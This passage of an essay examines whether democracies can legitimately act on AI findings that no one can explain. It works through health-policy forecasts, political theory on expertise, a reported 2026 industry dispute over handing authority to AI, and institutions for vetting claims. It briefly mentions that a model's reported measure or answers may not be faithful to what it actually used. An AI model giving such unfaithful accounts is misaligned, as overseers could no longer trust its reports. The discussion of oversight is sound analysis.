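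An opaque model weakens both safeguards. The chain of overlapping knowledge cannot begin if nobody understands the reasons for the forecast well enough to pass on even part of them. An opposition party could use a rival model, which might produce a different forecast. When human economists disagree about a tax, they can often trace the dispute to an assumption, such as how many people would work less, and then look for evidence about it. If both models are opaque, people may have only the two forecasts to compare, without the assumptions behind them.

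### Value choices inside a finding

The division of labour also assumes that aims and means stay separate. Suppose everyone accepts the following forecasts. The home visits prevent 1,000 deaths a year among people who then live another eight years on average. The same money spent on screening would prevent 300 deaths among people who then live another 40. Which programme does more good depends on how one counts:

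| Measure | Home visits | Screening | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 1,000 | 300 | Home visits |
| Years of life gained | 8,000 | 12,000 | Screening |
| Years of life, discounted at 1.5% a year | 7,490 | 8,970 | Screening |
| Years of life, discounted at 3.5% a year | 6,870 | 6,410 | Home visits |

Discounting means giving less weight to benefits that come later. At a rate r, a year of life t years from now counts as 1 ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ of a year. At 3.5%, a year of life ten years away counts as about 0.71 of a year. In Britain, the Treasury recommends 1.5% for effects on health, while NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service, normally uses 3.5%.

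A citizen who voted for "better health" has not chosen between these measures. If the model's output is only that screening does more good, it looks like a factual finding and hides the choice of measure. The list of measures may also be too short, since many older people value the visits for the company, which records of admissions and deaths do not show.

The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that value judgements also enter when scientists decide how much evidence is enough. We rightly demand more evidence that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug would be worse. A model that labels a treatment "safe" therefore applies some standard of evidence, and the people who would bear the risk might prefer a different standard.

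People can sometimes discover such choices without following the model. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to help the sickest patients, but the designers had trained the program to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers needed to know what the program predicted and to compare its scores with how ill the patients were, but they didn't have to interpret its inner workings.

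Christiano's division can therefore still hold when a model is opaque, if people have written down what the model is supposed to predict or maximise. Ministers can publish the forecasts under several measures and let parliament choose. This is much harder when someone asks a general-purpose AI system for the best health policy. No one has written down the system's measure of "best", which may vary with the wording of the question, and the measure it reports may not be the one it used. In that case citizens have handed over part of the choice of aims, probably without noticing.

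### Knowledge and authority

David Estlund accepts that some people probably know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule, an arrangement he calls "epistocracy". In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he puts the objection to the expert as a question: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that a government's authority needs a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view, which roughly means every reasonable view. Reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are, and can suspect that a supposedly wise group shares a bias nobody has yet identified, even after allowing for the known ones.

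Estlund was writing about groups of people, but his objection applies at least as well to AI models. An excellent forecasting record does not give a model the right to be obeyed, and citizens can reasonably suspect that it has biases its testers missed. The objection does not rule out advice, though. If parliament can reject the health model's recommendation, the model is an adviser and the minister is still in charge. But a member who wants to reject the recommendation may have no argument except "I don't understand it", and if that argument always loses, the model is making the decision in practice.

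Public reason theories hold that the state may coerce people only on grounds they can reasonably accept. In the best-known version, from *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls says that when citizens argue about the constitution and basic justice, they should appeal to common sense and to the methods and conclusions of science where these are not controversial, rather than to elaborate economic theories that are in dispute. Rawls did not apply the requirement in full to ordinary legislation, so a decision about home visits might fall outside it. Many later theorists apply it more widely.

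A conclusion that few people can follow can still meet Rawls's condition if it is uncontroversial. A theorem that several proof checkers have accepted would seem to qualify. The health forecast would qualify only if experts generally agreed that the model was reliable for decisions of this kind. Even then, the forecast would supply only one premise of the justification, and the minister would still need to defend the choice between deaths and years of life in terms that an 80-year-old who loses the visits could reasonably accept.

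Cristina Lafont is stricter about deference. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she objects to proposals to improve decisions by having citizens defer blindly to another group, whether experts or a randomly selected assembly. Deference is blind, in her sense, when citizens must accept whatever others decide and have no effective way to shape or contest it. She accepts that citizens delegate a great deal, but argues that they can govern themselves only if they can come to see the laws they live under as ones they could endorse on reflection. Anyone who wants a better policy therefore has to change other citizens' minds.

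She also argues, on practical grounds, that a government cannot achieve its goals without its citizens' support. Screening only works on people who turn up. If half of those invited distrust the policy and stay away, it prevents 150 deaths instead of 300, and the gain falls from 12,000 years of life to 6,000, which is less than the home visits achieve. A good model might have allowed for this, but its forecast would then depend on how well ministers could win public support for the policy without being able to explain it.

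### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, published in 2016, adapts Estlund's argument to computers. An algocracy is a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. Danaher puts aside the more familiar worry that governments collect data in secret, and asks what happens when the basis of their decisions is beyond people's understanding. The argument is short:

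1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems reduces the scope for both.
3. Such reliance is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an illustration. Software assigns each new item to wherever there is space, so a book may lie next to a kettle. The workers know the arrangement is meant to be efficient, but they can't find anything unless the software directs them. He fears that public decisions could come to resemble this warehouse, one sensible step at a time, as governments adopt systems that perform better.

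Danaher argues that citizens must be able to examine the factors a system uses, though not every detail of it, because they are moral equals and the state has power to coerce them. He therefore rejects the reply that the workers know enough, and that taxpayers likewise need to know only that a program picks out likely tax evaders. For the health model, his standard would require a description more detailed than "it improves health" and much less detailed than a list of the network's numbers. But some models may have no useful description at this level, such as those whose predictions come from adding up thousands of weak signals.

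*The Threat of Algocracy* does not call for a ban on algocratic systems. Danaher judges procedures by their results as well as by how they treat people, and gives a moral case for using such systems. Tax evasion takes money from public services, revenue agencies are short of staff, and programs can find patterns in financial records that officials miss. Danaher also discusses Tal Zarsky's suggestion that automated selection could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, but warns that programs can copy the same bias. Such gains have to be weighed against the loss of comprehension. Danaher thinks human review and similar remedies would struggle to fix this loss, and the paper ends pessimistically.

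Others would give results more weight. Richard Arneson, for instance, has argued that democracy is justified only if it produces better results than the alternatives. If the health model's policy really adds 4,000 years of life a year, insisting on a policy that parliament can follow means giving up those years, and the people who lose them might not think the explanation worth it. Alex John London makes the same kind of argument for medicine that is accurate but opaque. But citizens have a stronger claim to reasons than patients do, because a patient can refuse a treatment, while a citizen can't opt out of a tax or keep a service the state has closed.

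An intermediate position is to justify the procedure instead of each result. In December 1969 the United States held a lottery to decide the order in which it would draft young men. Officials drew 14 September first, and nobody could tell men born on that day why. The government could still justify the lottery, because it was supposed to give every birthday the same chance. Statisticians then noticed that birthdays late in the year had come up too early. Officials had not properly mixed the capsules containing the dates, and they used a better method for the next lottery.

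A parliament could similarly vote to rely on a model for a defined purpose because of its record, which members can understand. That would partly answer Estlund's objection, since elected representatives would have given the model its role and could take it away. It would probably not satisfy Danaher, because anyone can understand why a lottery treats everyone alike, but nobody can state why the health model favours one group over another.

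Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with opacity. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies to Danaher that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. This makes the objection to opacity easier to test. An opaque tax program, for example, violates a right if it leaves people unable to challenge a false accusation, but it may not if they can clear their names with ordinary bank records.

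Seth Lazar argued in 2024 that those who exercise power owe an explanation to the whole political community as well as to the people directly affected, because the community has to be able to tell whether they are using power legitimately. Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari concluded in 2022 that decisions made by machine learning generally fail a test of democratic legitimacy. In the theory they use, an authority's reasons must serve the lawmakers' aims and be accessible to the public. They add that the risk of failing varies with how an authority uses the system. Their test matters most for the health minister, who knows the lawmakers' aim but not whether the model's reasons served it.

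### Dependence on experts is old

The best reply to all these worries is that democracies already rely on knowledge that hardly any citizen can check. Few voters or members of parliament can follow a climate model or a central bank's forecast. If accountability required citizens to understand the reasons for policy, no modern state would ever have been accountable.

Climate models are opaque even to the people who build them. A large model combines programs that different teams wrote over decades to simulate the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that these parts interact so closely that scientists often cannot tell which one caused a model's success or failure. Governments are on the whole right to rely on the models anyway.

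But climate policy does not depend on these models alone. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 extra watts of heat per square metre, and the Earth gives off about 3.2 more watts per square metre for every degree it warms. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 1.2°C of warming. Large models help estimate how water vapour, clouds and ice change this figure, and together with other evidence they put the likely warming at 2.5 to 4°C. An interested citizen can follow the simple calculation and see what the models add to it. Experts and governments also submitted more than 78,000 comments on drafts of the UN climate panel's 2021 report, and its authors had to respond to them.

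Monetary policy is a good example of Christiano's division of labour. The British government sets a target of 2% inflation, and a committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. If inflation is more than one percentage point off target, the Bank's governor has to write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why and what the Bank will do about it. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, and in his letters the governor blamed much of it on energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Members of parliament questioned him. The Bank then asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, to review its forecasting, and in 2024 he reported serious shortcomings, including out-of-date software. The public could not have followed the forecasts, but the governor still explained the high inflation and answered questions, an outside expert judged the Bank's forecasting, and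 there was a plan for repairs.

AI may also make citizens less dependent on experts in some ways. Anyone can now ask a chatbot to explain a central bank's letter at any level and list the objections to it. Mark Coeckelbergh, writing in 2022 about AI and citizens' capacity to form their own political beliefs, worried instead that people will lose confidence in their own ability to know things. Both could happen, perhaps to different people.

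### Whether there is still somebody to question

Critics of opaque AI can answer that with older kinds of dependence, there is a person to question. Someone who keeps asking why the Bank's forecast was wrong will eventually reach an economist who built part of the model, can say what it assumes and will be embarrassed if the answer is bad. Bernanke could find the problems because there were people to interview and equations to read. A similar inquiry into the health model might find that everyone had done their job properly but no one knew why the forecast was wrong.

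This contrast is real but easy to overstate. Experts also know more than they can tell, as Michael Polanyi observed, and Danaher notes that a wise elite might be unable to put its reasons into words. An experienced nurse may correctly judge that a patient is about to get worse without being able to explain how she knows. The climate scientists Lenhard and Winsberg describe sometimes have to admit that they can't locate an error. In such cases human experts, too, can say only that the method has worked before.

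Certified results weaken accountability less than one might expect. Suppose a government adopts an encryption standard whose security argument relies on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. A parliamentary committee could ask what the hypothesis says, who checked the formal statement against it, how the proof checkers work and what would happen if one had a bug. People can answer all these questions, and their reputations depend on the answers. The committee could not find out why the hypothesis is true, but the decision depends on whether it is true, not on why. The reason would matter only if somebody wanted to extend the result.

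The health forecast is different because the reason behind it matters to the decision. The model's testers can answer for how they tested it and how often it was right. But they can't say whether that record still applies once the government ends the visits, a change that may not appear in the data. To know that, they would need to know what the model relied on. If the forecast rests on a pattern among patients who were receiving visits, it may fail as soon as the visits stop. A committee can ask a human analyst about this. So relying on an unexplained finding harms accountability most when a policy changes the conditions under which the model was tested, as ambitious policies usually do.

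The committee could also question the model at length. But its answers may not be faithful, and it isn't an actor that can face consequences in Bovens's sense. A ministry can stop using a model, but that is more like replacing a faulty instrument than dismissing a minister, so consequences have to fall on the people who chose, built or tested it.

### The dispute of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies quarrelled publicly over how much to hand over to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by the news site Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. People familiar with internal discussions told her of a consensus among some employees, rather than a company policy, that people will and in many cases should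 safely hand over authority. According to Mills, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others argue that if AI proved better than humans at averting disasters, people would have no good reason to keep control, and it might even be wrong to do so.

Mills supported this by citing Amodei, who had told the *New York Times* in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

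Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never trade away legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Here he is close to Estlund, since he grants that a more efficient ruler may still have no right to rule. He accused Axios of blurring the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

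Axios stood by its report. Castro says Amodei pointed to earlier essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) says he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. The two accounts may refer to different remarks.

Amodei's distinction works for clear cases, but the health minister's decision is a borderline one. The model completed a task by comparing two programmes, and the minister governed by signing the order. Yet if nobody can find grounds to disagree with the comparison, the model has also settled how to govern by completing its task. A democracy could lose much of its say over policy this way without ever deciding to let AI govern.

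Statements by Amodei's rivals leave the same gap. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* and endorsed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) reports that Amodei complained that rival executives repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. He has a commercial reason to criticise them, as they have to criticise him, but a slogan about control doesn't settle what a minister should do with a forecast that no one can explain.

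Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said at Harvard in October that the industry has a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball urged his audience to reject the consensus. He published the lecture in November as his own view and not necessarily OpenAI's. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a loss that could happen even if no one hands control to AI. Castro quotes his prediction that within 5 to 20 years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science.

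Politicians and religious leaders joined in. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament who question prime ministers, that humans must always retain control over AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants AI's future to be "shaped by elected governments serving the public", and warned of AI that improves itself in ways people cannot fully understand. He proposed an international agreement with four guardrails:

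- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it

These four promises would strengthen control, and the second and third would give forums more to examine. But someone can notice that a system is failing and stop it without being able to justify what it recommended when it seemed to be working. A government could keep all four promises and still be unable to tell the older people who lost their visits why that decision was justified.

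On 30 October, Pope Leo XIV told a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, so that people who suffer harm would confront a faceless entity (Leo XIV, 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. The requirement that control be informed is the hardest to satisfy, and he did not say how much a person has to understand. A minister who knows a model's track record but not the reasons for its findings is only partly informed.

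The Pope's last point was closer to Bovens than anything the executives said. He thinks people already know many of the ethical principles that should guide AI but lack institutions that can put them into practice. He called creating these institutions perhaps the most urgent challenge. They would need shared standards, independent oversight and clear lines of responsibility, so that people can examine decisions about AI, challenge them and obtain a remedy for harm.

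## How public bodies could accept or refuse such claims

Some institutions already rule on claims that nobody can fully explain, and scholars have proposed others for scientific disputes that laypeople can't settle alone. These institutions differ in who decides, what counts as evidence, who may object, and how mistakes get corrected.

### Licensing drugs that work for unknown reasons

A drug regulator doesn't need to know why a medicine works. In the United States, if the mechanism is unknown, the maker must state that on the label. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides mainly on the results of controlled trials. It long expected two successful trials, and since 1997 the law has let it accept one with supporting evidence. Such results can be strong evidence even if nobody understands the chemistry. Suppose a trial succeeds 90% of the time if the drug works and 2.5% of the time if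 it doesn't. One success is then 36 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, and two independent successes are about 1,300 times as likely.

Outside experts advise the FDA in public meetings, and anybody can petition it to change a decision. But the manufacturer has the strongest right to object, which can make mistakes slow to undo. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, on early evidence and on condition that its maker complete a larger trial. In that trial, which ended in 2019 and included about 1,700 women, 11.0% of those on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on a placebo. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the company asked for a hearing, and the drug remained approved until April 2023. A law passed in December 2022 sped up such withdrawals and let the agency require the larger trial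 to be under way before it approves a drug early.

Monitoring after approval can miss harms that look ordinary. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before Merck withdrew it in 2004, after a trial with a different purpose showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A doctor whose patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller, because heart attacks are common anyway. An opaque model's mistakes could go unnoticed in the same way if they look ordinary.

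The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 proposes a similar approach to AI models whose output companies submit as evidence about drugs. The company first states the question the model will answer and the role its answer will play. It then rates how much the decision depends on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. In one example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Both ratings are high, so the company needs strong evidence that the model is accurate. In January 2026, the American and European regulators agreed on ten principles for AI in drug development, which also tie the amount of testing to the risk.

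This approach suits opaque models because it depends mainly on how well a model performs in a stated role. But a developer can change a model overnight, whereas a licensed drug stays the same chemical, and the old trial may then provide little evidence about the new version. Many policies also take far longer than a drug to show results.

### The Clay Institute's prize rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, has unusually explicit rules for accepting a mathematical claim. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which dates from 2018, requires a solution to appear in a refereed publication, survive at least two years of examination and be generally accepted by mathematicians. The institute judges acceptance by evidence such as articles, conferences and awards related to the solution. If it then decides to look closely, it appoints a committee of at least three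 people, two of them experts in the field.

Anyone can look for errors during the two years, but nobody has a formal right to object. The institute's decisions are final. Its deliberations normally stay secret for 50 years, and it gives no explanation to people whose solutions it evaluates. It can reconsider a refusal two years after new information emerges, but the rules contain no procedure for taking back a prize. A charity can give away its own money on these terms, but a public body that worked this way would be hard to hold to account.

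The Clay Mathematics Institute has announced no decision on the AI proofs. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the institute's process as "deliberately unhurried". According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, OpenAI does not intend to seek the prize, though this may make little difference because the institute does not accept submissions. In its December statement on the Riemann proof, the institute acknowledged that its rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but it still considers their principles valid and the slow pace valuable.

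Alpöge released only code on a website, which is not a refereed publication, so his two-year waiting period has probably not begun. The institute can relax its publication requirements if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. It was flexible in 2010, under earlier rules, when it awarded the prize for the Poincaré conjecture to Grigori Perelman, who had only posted his proof online and who turned the prize down.

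Waiting two more years would add little evidence that a formally verified theorem is true, but it would give people time to work out what the proof has achieved. In September, Scientific American said OpenAI's proof had solved the Navier–Stokes problem as the institute wrote it, but not as many experts imagined it, because the proof relies on an outside force that pushes the fluid. By late November, Tao was discussing an AI-assisted proof that needs no such force.

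Deciding who deserves credit also takes time. Tristan Buckmaster insisted that the key ideas behind OpenAI's proof came from Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, and the rules let the institute include people who did earlier work in a prize. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI is the paper's only named author, although mathematicians and AI models had worked on it together. Understanding the proof was slower still, and Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians had learned little from it two weeks after the announcement.

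Delaying a prize for a theorem does little harm, because anyone can use the theorem before its discoverer wins. A slow decision on an effective drug does much more harm, because patients are waiting for it.

### Kantrowitz's science court and Pamuk's revision

Regulators and prize committees rely on experts, who sometimes contradict each other in public. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a new institution for such disputes, which the press named the science court. *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts* (Field, 2000) describes the version that a US presidential task force under Kantrowitz set out in 1976. Scientists on each side would argue their case in public and cross-examine each other, while a neutral referee kept order. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute. They would list the points on which the two sides agreed,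 rule on the disputed facts, and could suggest research to clear up the rest. Other institutions would then decide on policy. The task force had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth", and hoped only to give urgent decisions a credible basis.

No government has convened such a court. An attempt in Minnesota, over the health effects of a high-voltage power line, failed. Kantrowitz found that presidential campaigns readily promised experiments, but elected officials did not want to limit their freedom to state the facts as they liked. Critics also doubted that anyone can separate facts from policy in a dispute about risk.

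Hearings modelled on trials can also be slow. Field recalls a US hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5% or 90% peanuts, which lasted over ten years and produced more than 7,700 pages of transcript. Robert Kates took part in a science court on climate policy for the World Bank, and writes in The Scientist's *Science Court* that its adversarial nature discouraged him. Allan Mazur had helped to develop the proposal, but in *The Science Court* (1993) he concluded from experiments at universities that the judges were probably unnecessary. Field adds that the two sides in such experiments often settled many of their differences early. This may be because people don't see the weak points in their own case until they have to defend it.

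The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk would replace the scientist judges with a jury of randomly selected citizens. Pamuk's *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* begins with the swine flu scare of 1976. After an outbreak at an army base in which one soldier died, the head of the US disease control agency telephoned his advisers to make sure that none would oppose vaccinating the whole country. Forty million Americans were vaccinated, but the pandemic never came, and the vaccine turned out to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. A later inquiry concluded that the scientists had been overconfident and that the committee had suppressed dissent for the sake of consensus.

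In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), Pamuk rejects Kantrowitz's strict division between facts and values, arguing that people can't debate the science apart from its use. The jury in her science court would therefore answer a policy question, such as how strict a lockdown should be. *Judging the Science*, Alexander Stern's review in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how citizens would start a case by petition and argue one side, while the court's staff would argue the other. Both sides would recruit scientists. The verdict would only be advisory, and Stern worries that legislators could ignore it or that the most extreme activists could take over the hearings. Pamuk agrees that jurors would need better scientific literacy than most people have now, but not a doctorate.

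Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?* describes a small science court at the University of Minnesota, a course in which students since 2018 have argued questions such as federal investment in nuclear power before a jury of local volunteers. One juror trusted what he heard because he considered the students impartial, but advocates in a real dispute would seldom be seen that way.

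Either court would struggle with an opaque model's forecast, because cross-examination mostly tests a witness's reasons. Lawyers or rival scientists could still ask how the developers chose their data and whether the test cases resemble the proposed policy. Kantrowitz's judges could also suggest further research, which may be the most useful idea for such cases. For a model, that might be a new test designed by someone other than its developer.

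### What citizens have done with technical questions

In 2016 the government of South Australia asked a jury of about 350 citizens whether the state should store high-level nuclear waste from other countries. An official commission had forecast a profit of more than A$100 billion over the project's 120-year life. The jurors heard experts over three weekends, and two thirds of them said the state should not pursue the plan under any circumstances. They could not produce a better forecast, but they concluded that the economic case relied on unsupported assumptions. Many also distrusted the government to manage the project and objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented. The opposition party came out against the plan, and the government dropped it the next year.

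A random sample of 350 people would almost never produce a two-thirds majority if the public were evenly divided. But people who agree to spend three weekends on nuclear waste may differ from those who decline. The jurors may also have turned down a good project. They had to decide how much of the state's future to risk on a 120-year forecast that nobody could check in time.

In 2019, two English juries with 18 members each compared imaginary AI systems over five days. The most accurate system gave no explanation for its decisions. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021 that the jurors put accuracy first for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. For hiring and criminal justice, the jurors valued explanations at least as much as accuracy, partly because an explanation can show people how to improve their prospects.

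Members of a citizens' jury usually know far less than the expert witnesses, but that disadvantage shrinks when no expert can explain a finding. Jurors still need help to judge how well the developers tested the model, but they can decide for themselves which mistakes they would tolerate and whether the right people would bear the risk. A government may still disregard their conclusions. In June 2020, the 150 randomly selected members of the French Citizens' Convention on Climate made 149 proposals, and President Macron promised to take forward all but three. Eight months later, the members rated the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10.

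### Design choices and their costs

Whoever decides whether to accept a claim will need people who can repeat the developer's checks. Rechecking the Riemann proof took a few hours on a large university computer. But Kevin Buzzard could not compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until the company lent him a machine. Retraining a large model to see whether its findings hold up can cost as much as building it. In July 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with about 5,400 AI chips, and it plans to expand public computing for research twentyfold by 2030. Governments could reserve part of such capacity for rechecking, but that would leave less for new research.

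The checkers' independence matters as much as their equipment. US regulators let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and a flaw in its flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. A public body could instead charge developers a fee and choose the checkers itself. Outside checkers would probably know less about a system than its developers, so they would need access to those developers. Under the international agreement Andy Burnham has proposed, independent experts would check how developers manage risks. Governments would have to extend these checks to a system's findings, because a model that is safe to operate can still be wrong about a policy.

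The American appeals judge David Bazelon thought courts should leave scientific disputes to accountable officials but make agencies disclose the evidence they heard, their assumptions and their doubts. A court could apply this to an opaque forecast by making the agency disclose the exact question officials asked, the test results, and any runs that gave a different answer, so that people could see and challenge them.

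Experts do not always welcome such openness. In 1997 a US court ruled that committees of the National Academy of Sciences had to follow a law on public meetings when they advised federal agencies. According to Field, a bill to exempt them went through Congress in four days. Sheila Jasanoff (2006), who studies the role of science in government, warns that excessive or premature demands for disclosure can discourage risky research. Some findings, such as an attack on encryption that criminals could use, also need to stay secret for a time. A panel of outside experts with security clearance could examine these and publish its verdict, along with a date for releasing the evidence.

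Governments can also adopt a policy in stages. If the health minister ended home visits nationwide, the minister could not tell whether this had killed anyone, because flu alone can change the usual 20,000 winter deaths among frail older people by 1,000. If the minister ended them only in randomly chosen districts, flu should affect the districts with and without visits about equally. The table assumes that the visits prevent 1,000 deaths a year nationwide, all in winter.

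| Share of districts that lose the visits | Extra deaths there | Typical chance variation in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 100 | About 50 |
| One half | 500 | About 140 |
| All | 1,000 | No comparison possible |

Using half the districts rather than a tenth gives a much clearer answer but causes 400 more deaths. Differences between real districts would also blur the comparison. The screening that replaces the visits would take decades to show benefits, so a first stage could test only half of the forecast.

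If an approval expires, the developer has to show that the system still works, rather than critics having to show that it has stopped working. The EU requires conditional licences for medicines to be renewed every year, while ordinary licences last five years at first. An approval for an AI system could also end whenever the developer changes the model. But repeated reviews are expensive, and a useful system might lose its approval because the regulator is short of staff.

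Liability gives developers a reason to look for errors. Under a revised EU directive, people can claim compensation for harm from defective software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and the technology's complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. This could help a patient harmed by an opaque diagnostic program. It would do little for a government that acted on a bad economic forecast, since the directive mainly covers injury and damage to property or data.

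Governments can write liability for bad advice into contracts. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay part of a fee of about A$440,000 for a report on welfare penalties that it had written for the Australian government, partly with AI. An academic had found invented references in the report. Anyone could look up those references, but by the time a forecast for 2060 turns out to be wrong, the firm that sold it may no longer exist.

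A public body might also want to refuse a recommendation without disputing the finding behind it. Since 2015, EU members have been able to ban the cultivation of a genetically modified crop that has passed the EU's safety assessment, on grounds such as land use or farming policy, and more than half have done so. A parliament could similarly refuse an AI recommendation because no one can justify it to the people it would make worse off. But refusing a good recommendation does harm, often to people who had no part in the refusal. The right to refuse would be easier to defend if parliament had to publish an estimate of the harm each refusal would do.

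### A theorem, a medical predictor and an irreversible policy

These choices lead to different procedures for different claims, such as those about the Riemann hypothesis, a program that reads breast scans, or the predicted effects of releasing a gene drive (a genetic change that spreads through a wild species because nearly all offspring inherit it).

| | Riemann hypothesis | Breast-scan program | Gene-drive forecast |
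|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each body that wants to use it | A regulator, then each hospital | Parliaments of all affected countries, advised by citizens' juries |
| Evidence | Several kernels; a reviewed formal statement | Randomised trials; monitoring | Tests of parts of the forecast |
| Who may object | Anyone who can run a kernel or read the definitions | Patients, doctors and outside researchers | Everyone affected, before the release |
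| Undoing a mistake | Recheck whatever relied on it | Suspend the program | Probably impossible |

A standards agency that wants to base an encryption standard on the generalised Riemann hypothesis has no reason to wait for the Clay Institute or for a readable proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two private organisations had endorsed the proof's code by the day after its release. The agency should still run the proof-checking kernels itself and ask number theorists to confirm that the formal statement is the one it needs. If someone later found an error, software could list every formal result that used the theorem. But replacing encryption in millions of devices would take years, so the agency should require manufacturers to make the algorithm easy to change.

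As with drugs, a regulator can license the breast-scan program for the kinds of patients and scanners in its trials. The licence should expire when the developer changes the model, and hospitals should suspend the program if confirmed errors exceed a set limit. Hospitals would therefore need to keep enough radiologists to take over, which uses up part of the savings. A right to refuse is easy to grant here, because a woman can have only radiologists read her scan without preventing others from using the program.

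The gene drive decision is much harder. Suppose an AI model forecasts that releasing mosquitoes with a certain gene drive will end malaria in a region and do no serious ecological harm over the next century. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year worldwide, so refusing is not a safe default. Researchers can test whether the drive spreads among caged mosquitoes, and then release a version designed to die out after some generations. But no trial of reasonable length can test a forecast about the next century, and nobody could recall the mosquitoes or compensate people for a damaged ecosystem.

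Suppose malaria kills 10,000 people a year in the region, and five years of further tests have an even chance of exposing a serious flaw in the forecast if there is one. If the forecast is right, the delay leads to 50,000 deaths. If there is a 10% chance that it is wrong, waiting is worthwhile only if the harm from the release would be at least as bad as 900,000 deaths, since 0.1 × 0.5 × 900,000 = 0.9 × 50,000. If the chance is 50%, the threshold falls to 100,000. The decision therefore depends on how likely the forecast is to be wrong, as well as on how citizens weigh a damaged ecosystem against human lives. The model has no track record of century-long forecasts from which to estimate that likelihood. A parliament in this position has good reason to refuse the permanent release for now and pay for the temporary one, along with more bed nets and medicines, which would prevent some of the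 deaths caused by waiting.
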